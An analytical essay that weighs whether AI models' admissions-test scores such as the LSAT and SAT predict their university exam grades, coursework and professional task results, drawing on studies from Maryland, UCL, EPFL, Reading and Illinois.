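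Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2023), in *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, gave models questions that should be easy for anyone who can read an LSAT passage. Typically, a model read a sentence about who had deceived whom, then had to say whether one of the people had deceived another. Together, the seven models did no better than chance, while 400 people gave mostly correct answers. The best model, ChatGPT-4, scored 83%.

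ChatGPT-4's result is less striking than the headline suggests, because the researchers compared it with the 51 people who got everything right, and the other 349 people also made mistakes. But it still missed about one in six very simply worded questions, even though GPT-4 had by then scored in the 88th percentile on the LSAT. None of the seven models is current, so their error rates are weak evidence about today's models.

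### Putting people and models on one scale

Instead of relying on a total score, researchers can describe what each question requires. ADeLe, a method that Zhou and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026, rates questions on 18 dimensions, including comprehension, attention, several kinds of reasoning and knowledge of different subjects. A rubric written with experts defines each level of demand. Researchers record how often a model succeeds at each level to build a profile of its abilities. They then compare that profile with the demands of a new question to predict whether the model will answer it correctly.

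The ADeLe Team tested these forecasts on 15 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and several Llama models. It measured the forecasts' accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen question the model got right was given a higher chance of success than one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5, and always ranking the correctly answered question higher scores 1.

| Model | New questions from familiar tasks | Questions from unfamiliar tasks |
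|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| o1 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Average of 15 models | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The second column is more impressive because it is closer to what people want from an exam score. Accuracy fell only slightly when the tasks were new. But the forecasts start from a detailed profile, which a single LSAT total doesn't contain. They also rank questions by how likely the model is to succeed, and ranking them well doesn't guarantee that a 90% forecast comes true nine times in ten.

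The ADeLe Team also used the ratings to check whether 14 benchmarks measure the abilities they claim to measure. The SAT and LSAT question sets both scored 0%, meaning that, according to ADeLe, none of the claimed abilities matched the ones the questions measured. MMLU-Pro scored 17%, and the highest score was 40%. These low scores suggest that a benchmark's name may not describe what it measures. They don't show that the LSAT is a bad test for students, since it predicts first-year law grades however one labels the abilities behind it.

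An advantage of setting difficulty levels with a rubric, rather than from test-takers' answers, is that the levels don't change when the test-takers do. The ADeLe Team makes a similar criticism of factor analysis. An ability that every model in a sample has, or that every model lacks, can't appear as a factor because the models don't differ in it. A study could therefore find a single general factor among models and still miss the ability that most separates them from people. However, the 15 forecasts are all about models, so they don't show whether a person and a model at the same level would succeed on the same questions.

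In August 2026, an extension of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which ranks AI models, added nine groups of human test-takers, from average people to committees of experts. Most people get nearly perfect scores on abstract visual puzzles such as those in ARC-AGI, but do little better than guessing on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many models show the opposite pattern.

No single Rasch scale can reproduce both patterns, because it must rank the puzzles and the science questions in the same order of difficulty for people and models. The single-scale version of the index avoided this problem by leaving out eight benchmarks that people find easy, so it compared people and models mostly on benchmarks that suit models.

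The fuller version instead used four scales, for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks done on a computer, and older question-answering benchmarks. The best models scored above every human group on scientific knowledge. They had probably passed average people on the puzzles, but not experts. They were about level with skilled generalists on the practical tasks.

These placements are uncertain because only 6% of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score. To get a stable answer, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as less skilled people on every scale, and that each new model in a family tends to improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models still ranked below the average person on the puzzles.

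### Is the gap closing?

Models now make fewer of the mistakes that people find strange. In Zeinfeld and colleagues' chemistry and entrance exam data, newer chatbots did so much better than older ones that the scores formed two separate clusters. Visual puzzles that were trivial for people and nearly impossible for early models no longer reliably distinguish the two. Lei and colleagues suggest that reasoning models could help explain the remaining differences. They propose measuring a question's difficulty for models by how much written reasoning o1 needs to solve it, and report that this reduces the mismatch they found.

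But models that score higher do not always resemble people more closely in which questions they get wrong. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* describes earlier research in which small models sometimes matched people better than large ones did. A possible explanation is that small models, like students, still fail the hard questions. A stronger model solves those too, and its few remaining mistakes may have little to do with what people find difficult.

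This hardly matters to someone who only wants correct answers to exam questions, since a model that gets 99% right will get nearly all of the easy ones right too. It matters more outside the exam, because the simple things a lawyer does every day, such as noticing that a client has attached the wrong document, may never have appeared on the LSAT or any other test.

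## Do a model's exam scores forecast its marks in courses or its results at work?

Several universities have marked AI models' answers to their own final exams, and one group of researchers had a model do the work for a whole course. We can therefore compare the grades a model's admissions-test score would predict with the grades it got.

### What a study needs to show prediction

A study of one model can contradict a forecast, but it can't show that scores predict grades. Based on the relationship between scores and grades among students, GPT-4's LSAT score forecasts law school grades about 0.7 standard deviations above the average applicant's. But about 95% of people with this score would get grades between 0.9 standard deviations below that average and 2.3 above it, so nearly any result for GPT-4, other than a very poor one, would fit the forecast.

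Testing only two models reveals little about whether exam scores forecast grades. A straight line passes through any two points, so two models with different scores and different grades always give a correlation of exactly 1 or −1. Even if scores and grades are unrelated, they will rank three models in the same order one time in six.

Even a large study can't show whether admissions scores predict grades if all its models score nearly the same. The best models in Ku's tests had nearly the same LSAT scores, so a study of those models alone couldn't show whether the LSAT predicts grades among weaker ones.

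A good study would give the LSAT and a large set of law exams to several dozen models, including some mediocre ones. Such a set already exists. The Faculty Lounge's *Another Paper on AI and Law School Performance* (2025) describes LEXam, a benchmark that researchers at ETH Zürich built from 340 exams in 116 law courses. Of its 4,886 questions, 2,841 require a long written answer.

### From failing grades to good ones

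ChatGPT's first results in courses were poor. In *A Preliminary Exploration of the Disruption of a Generative AI Systems* (2024), engineering faculty graded its answers to their own assignments and exams. It earned 60.6%, a D, in one course and between 24% and 33% on the three exams in another. At the University of Minnesota, four law professors mixed its answers with their students' and graded them without knowing which were which. ChatGPT barely passed, according to a Reuters summary posted by the Association of American Law Schools.

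GPT-4 did much better in psychology. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) submitted 63 sets of GPT-4 answers under the names of 33 invented students at the University of Reading. The markers knew nothing about the study and flagged only four. On average, GPT-4's grades were about five percentage points above the students', or half the width of a British degree class. Only 16% of student submissions scored above GPT-4's median grade in the same module.

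GPT-4's SAT scores would have been a fair guide here. They were around the 90th percentile, and a student with those scores would also be expected to get above-average grades. But Scarfe and colleagues could only use exams that students took at home, with books and the internet available, so some students may have used ChatGPT too.

Borges, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) ran the largest early study, *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?*, using 5,579 questions from exams, assignments and exercises in 50 science and engineering courses at EPFL, a Swiss technical university. They asked each model every question in eight ways and took its most common answer. GPT-4 got 65.8% right and GPT-3.5 got 52.2%, the order their SAT, GRE and LSAT scores would predict.

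The EPFL percentages are rough. GPT-4 itself graded the written answers. On a sample, its average grade was within 3% of the human graders' average, but it was off by as much as 26% in one course. The study also left out every question with a diagram, and these made up a large part of the 57% of the material that the researchers discarded.

By 2025 a model could match the average student in a demanding subject. Walker, Kalaydzhieva and colleagues tested GPT-4o on all eight first-year math exams at University College London (*Generative AI performance in core undergraduate mathematics*, 2025). They copied its answers by hand so that markers couldn't tell them from students' scripts. GPT-4o averaged 71.1 out of 100, and the 128 students who took all eight exams averaged 69.1. The difference could easily be due to chance.

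### Law school finals

The best series of results comes from the University of Maryland, where Andrew Blair-Stanek, Donald Tobin and other law professors have given their final exams to successive OpenAI models and graded the answers on the same curve as their students'. TaxProf Blog reported the 2025 results in *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025) and the 2026 results in *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026).

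The table lists the grades next to LSAT results, most of which come from a model closely related to the one that took the finals.

| Model that took the finals | LSAT result, and whose it is | Grades in law courses |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, first version (Minnesota) | 149, GPT-3.5 | Bare pass |
| GPT-4-turbo (Maryland) | 163, GPT-4 | B+ to D |
| o3 (Maryland, 2025) | 98th or 99th percentile (an estimate), o1 | Three A+s, an A, an A−, two B+s, a B |
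| GPT-5.5 (Maryland, 2026) | 180, GPT-5 | Two A+s, five grades in the A range, a B+ |

From the first row to the third, grades rise with LSAT scores. Someone who used the LSAT to guess which of these models would get the best law school grades would have been right, but so would someone who picked the newest model. With so few models, we can't tell whether LSAT scores improve on a prediction made from release dates alone.

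The LSAT was a worse guide to how good the grades would be. At a law school where students typically score about 163, a student with GPT-4's score would probably get average grades. Many law schools set their average at about a B or B+. If Maryland does too, GPT-4-turbo's grades of B+ to D were mostly below average. They were modestly lower than predicted, but well within the range for a student with the same score.

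The professors think progress may have stalled, since GPT-5.5 did not do noticeably better than o3 and arguably did worse. If an A+ counts as 4.3, o3's grades average about 3.8 and GPT-5.5's average between 3.8 and 4.0, so GPT-5.5 did at least as well. The argument that it did worse depends on excluding o3's two lowest grades that had an outside explanation, which would raise o3's average to about 4.0. None of these differences means much, because there were only eight exams a year and another professor might have graded the essays differently. The professors also say that the plateau may be noise.

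Grades and test scores also leave little room for improvement to show, because no model can get more than an A+ or a 180 on the LSAT.

The reasons for o3's low grades are more informative than the averages. In Secured Transactions, the professors forgot to give it part of the instructions. In Administrative Law, its worst exam, it didn't know that the Supreme Court had overruled *Chevron*, a central case in the subject, because the ruling came after its training data ended. A student would have learned about the ruling in class, but o3's grade depended on its training cutoff, which no admissions test measures.

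Giving a model the course materials doesn't necessarily solve this. On one exam, o3 did slightly worse when the professors gave it 70,000 words of class notes. That was only one trial, and it doesn't show how o3 would have done with just the one missing case.

### Are a model's grades more uneven than a student's?

A student's average is useful partly because her grades in different courses tend to be similar. The University College London data let us check whether this is also true of a model. The last column shows how far GPT-4o's mark was from the students' average, in standard deviations of the students' marks.

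| Math exam | GPT-4o | Students | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multivariable Calculus | 86.2 | 63.7 | +1.45 |
| Real Analysis | 81.4 | 67.2 | +0.75 |
| Mechanics and Dynamics | 71.6 | 65.5 | +0.37 |
| Applied Mathematics | 74.2 | 69.4 | +0.29 |
| Calculus and Probability | 76.8 | 75.4 | +0.10 |
| Groups and Matrices | 63.6 | 70.6 | −0.45 |
| Integration | 53.8 | 66.8 | −0.52 |
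| Logic and Linear Algebra | 61.4 | 74.0 | −0.84 |

GPT-4o's eight differences have a standard deviation of 0.75. The comparable figure for a typical student depends on how strongly students' marks on different exams correlate. Walker and colleagues say only that this correlation is high, but we can calculate it from their other figures. Students' marks have a standard deviation of about 17 points on a single exam and 15.1 points when averaged over eight exams, which implies a correlation of about 0.74 between any two exams. A typical student's results then have a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.74), or 0.51, around their own average.

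GPT-4o's marks were about one and a half times as uneven as a typical student's. If students' marks follow a bell curve, about one student in 30 would have marks at least this uneven, so the result is unusual but not extreme. All eight exams were in mathematics, and the difference might be larger across subjects such as history, chemistry and law.

Walker and colleagues describe the model as far more consistent than students because its average over the eight exams varied by only 1.5 marks between attempts, while students' averages varied by 15.1. But this compares repeated attempts by one model with single attempts by 128 different people.

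Some of GPT-4o's weak results had causes that are rare among students. In the Integration exam, it lost marks for using results that the university doesn't teach until the third year. In a number theory question, it correctly solved 7x ≡ 1 (mod 40), a step meant to help with a later part, but often didn't use the answer there.

In the EPFL results, GPT-4 also did better in master's courses than in bachelor's courses, because the master's courses had more text and code and fewer mathematical derivations. A university would not expect this of a student, and normally admits people to a master's program because they did well in their bachelor's courses.

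At Reading, GPT-4 outperformed students in the first- and second-year modules but did worse than most of them in the only final-year module. That module had just three GPT-4 submissions, so its result is weak evidence about advanced courses. Borges and colleagues had students' results for a sample of 197 EPFL questions, and GPT-4 tended to do well on the ones that students did well on. The main exceptions again involved derivations and long calculations.

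### Exams and coursework

A college grade usually includes more than exams. In *The Lazy Student's Dream*, Puthumanaillam, Bretl and Ornik (2025) had the free version of ChatGPT do all the work, about 115 pieces, for a third-year course in aerospace control systems at the University of Illinois. To imitate a student making as little effort as possible, they pasted in the questions and handed in what came back.

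| Part of the course | ChatGPT | Class average |
|---|---|---|
| Homework | 90.4% | 91.4% |
| Exams | 89.7% | 84.8% |
| Projects | 64.3% | 81.0% |
| Whole course | 82.2% | 85.0% |

ChatGPT would have earned a B, like the average student. Its exam results alone would have led a professor to expect a higher grade. It scored five points above the class average on exams but 17 points below it on projects. Judging from the overall figures, projects made up about 30% of the grade. If they had made up 60%, ChatGPT would have finished with about 75%.

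ChatGPT's exam score is slightly inflated because it comes from the most helpful prompting method, which included the relevant lecture notes and follow-up prompts to check the math. With only a screenshot of each question and one attempt, ChatGPT got 85.3% on the midterms.

The projects required students to program a controller, analyze its behavior and write a report. ChatGPT's code usually did the basic job but didn't fit together well as a system or handle errors, and its reports justified design choices poorly. The researchers submitted the code essentially as ChatGPT wrote it, while a student can run her program, see it fail and fix it. Newer systems can also run and revise their own code, which may have narrowed this gap.

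This model did well on the exams but poorly on the projects, although people usually assume that a student who does well on exams will do at least reasonably well on projects. A good exam result therefore doesn't guarantee a good project, but one model in one course can't show how well exam scores predict project scores across models.

### Finishing long pieces of work

SAT and GRE scores predict students' grades better than they predict whether students finish their degrees. A model doesn't enroll in a degree, so the closest equivalent is finishing a long task without anyone's help.

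In the EPFL study, GPT-4 passed between 80% and 100% of the sampled courses in each of nine programs when the pass mark was 50%, and between 27% and 57% when it was 70%. These figures probably overstate how close it is to completing a degree, because they exclude labs and projects, the kind of work that ChatGPT did worst on in Illinois. A student who fails a required course can also study and retake it, while a model with fixed weights would probably fail again unless someone gave it better materials or a different prompt.

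*MIT report says AI can now complete most university assignments* (Cullen, 2026) describes a later MIT finding that AI can credibly complete most of the university's undergraduate assignments. This is a stronger result than GPT-4's at EPFL, but completing individual assignments is different from completing a long project in which each step depends on the last.

Small error rates add up over a long task. Suppose a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of work, and completes half of the tasks that take a person h hours. Its chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours is then

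P = 2^(−t/h)

Setting P to 0.8 gives t = 0.32h, the length of task the model completes 80% of the time. A model that completes half of all ten-hour tasks would complete 80% of three-hour tasks, approximately, and 99% of tasks that take about nine minutes. So a statement about how long a model can work means little without a success rate.

Real tasks don't follow this formula exactly. A model that notices and corrects its mistakes will do better on long tasks than the formula predicts. A model may also nearly always succeed at some tasks and nearly always fail at others of the same length. A 50% success rate could mean that the model is unreliable or that it can do half of the tasks very reliably. In the second case, a user who knows which half can trust the model with those tasks.

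As tasks get longer, their success rates also depend more on whether small errors count. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey on GPT 5.5, Clio vs the Status Quo, Legal Innovators +* (2026) quotes results from Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms. On Harvey's set of legal tasks, GPT-5.5 earned 91.7% of available marks but a perfect score on only 43% of tasks.

Both figures come from the same work. If each task had ten separate requirements and GPT-5.5 had a 91.7% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all ten about 42% of the time. With thirty requirements, it would meet them all only 7% of the time. Exams give credit for each point earned, so a law student can get an A while missing several. A client who relies on a contract may care more about the 43% of tasks in which every requirement was met, depending on whether the points missed in the others were serious.

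### Work outside the university

The strictest test of GPT-5.5 is Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark Berkeley researchers built with more than 300 industry experts. Its tasks span over 50 industries and range from audio processing to theoretical physics. GPT-5.5 passed 24% of the time and Claude Fable 5 passed 22%, while Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok models were all below 16%, according to *Daily Californian* results reproduced in the UCLA Faculty Association's *No Grade Inflation at Berkeley for AI* (2026).

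In the same year, GPT-5.5 got mostly A's on law finals and had a 24% pass rate on professional tasks. The gap doesn't measure how much worse the model is at work than at exams, because an attempt at a professional task passes only with a perfect score, whereas law professors grade on a curve. The professional benchmark also covers far more fields than anyone could master, so even a lawyer who got straight A's would fail most of its audio-processing tasks.

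The results do show that top exam scores don't mean a model can be left to do professional work in general. A's in law school show that a person is good at law, but nobody would infer from them that she can edit audio. People may be more tempted to make that kind of inference about a model, because it does well on exams in so many subjects.

Agents' Last Exam tested several models, and some passed its professional tasks much more often than others. These results could be compared with the models' LSAT scores. But if those scores are as close together at the top of the scale as those of the best models Ku tested, they can't explain the differences in pass rates.

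Exam results are a better guide when the work resembles an exam. Stanford (2026) reports a study of whether AI models could tutor students in contract law. Sixteen law professors made nearly 3,000 comparisons between pairs of anonymous answers, and preferred the AI's answer to another professor's 75% of the time. A model that writes excellent answers on a law final should also be good at this task.

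The result supports a narrow forecast, because answering a student's question about contract law takes much the same knowledge and writing as answering a professor's question on a final. The study doesn't show that a model would be good at the rest of a tutor's job, such as noticing that a student has misunderstood something she didn't ask about. The professors may also have preferred some answers because they were more polished. All 3,000 comparisons came from just sixteen people, so their individual tastes strongly affect the result.

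### A model by itself and a person using one

In all the studies above, the model did the work with little or no human help. Much of the other evidence about AI in universities and law firms is about people using a model, which is a different question.

Igor Chirikov of the University of California, Berkeley, analyzed more than 500,000 grades from a large public university in Texas. In courses with many writing and coding assignments, the share of A's rose by 13 percentage points after ChatGPT appeared, according to The Decoder's *AI is inflating student grades*. This was an increase of about 30%, so the share must have risen from roughly 43% to 56%. Axios' *The ChatGPT era prompts a boom in A-graded coursework* (2026) adds that grades rose more in courses where homework counts for more than in-class exams.

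That pattern suggests that models can do homework well enough to raise a student's grade. We can't infer from it what grade a model would get alone, because students choose when to use the model and can correct its answers. If a weak student can use a model to hand in the same homework as a strong one, their grades will differ less, and SAT scores should correlate less with grades in those courses.

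The best-known failures are in legal practice. By June 2026, people had identified more than 1,000 American court cases involving material that AI had made up, according to National Law Review's *The Law School Deans Driving AI Innovation in Legal Education* (2026). Best Law Firms' *AI Is Crushing Law School Exams* contrasts o3's A+ grades with the errors and sanctions that law firms risk when they use AI tools.

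The contrast is fair as a warning but weak evidence about how well exam scores predict legal work. The incidents involve many tools, and nobody knows how many filings used AI without a problem. In each incident, a lawyer or litigant also failed to check the citations before sending them to a judge. To find out whether models with higher exam scores invent fewer cases, someone would have to give many models the same research assignments and check every citation.
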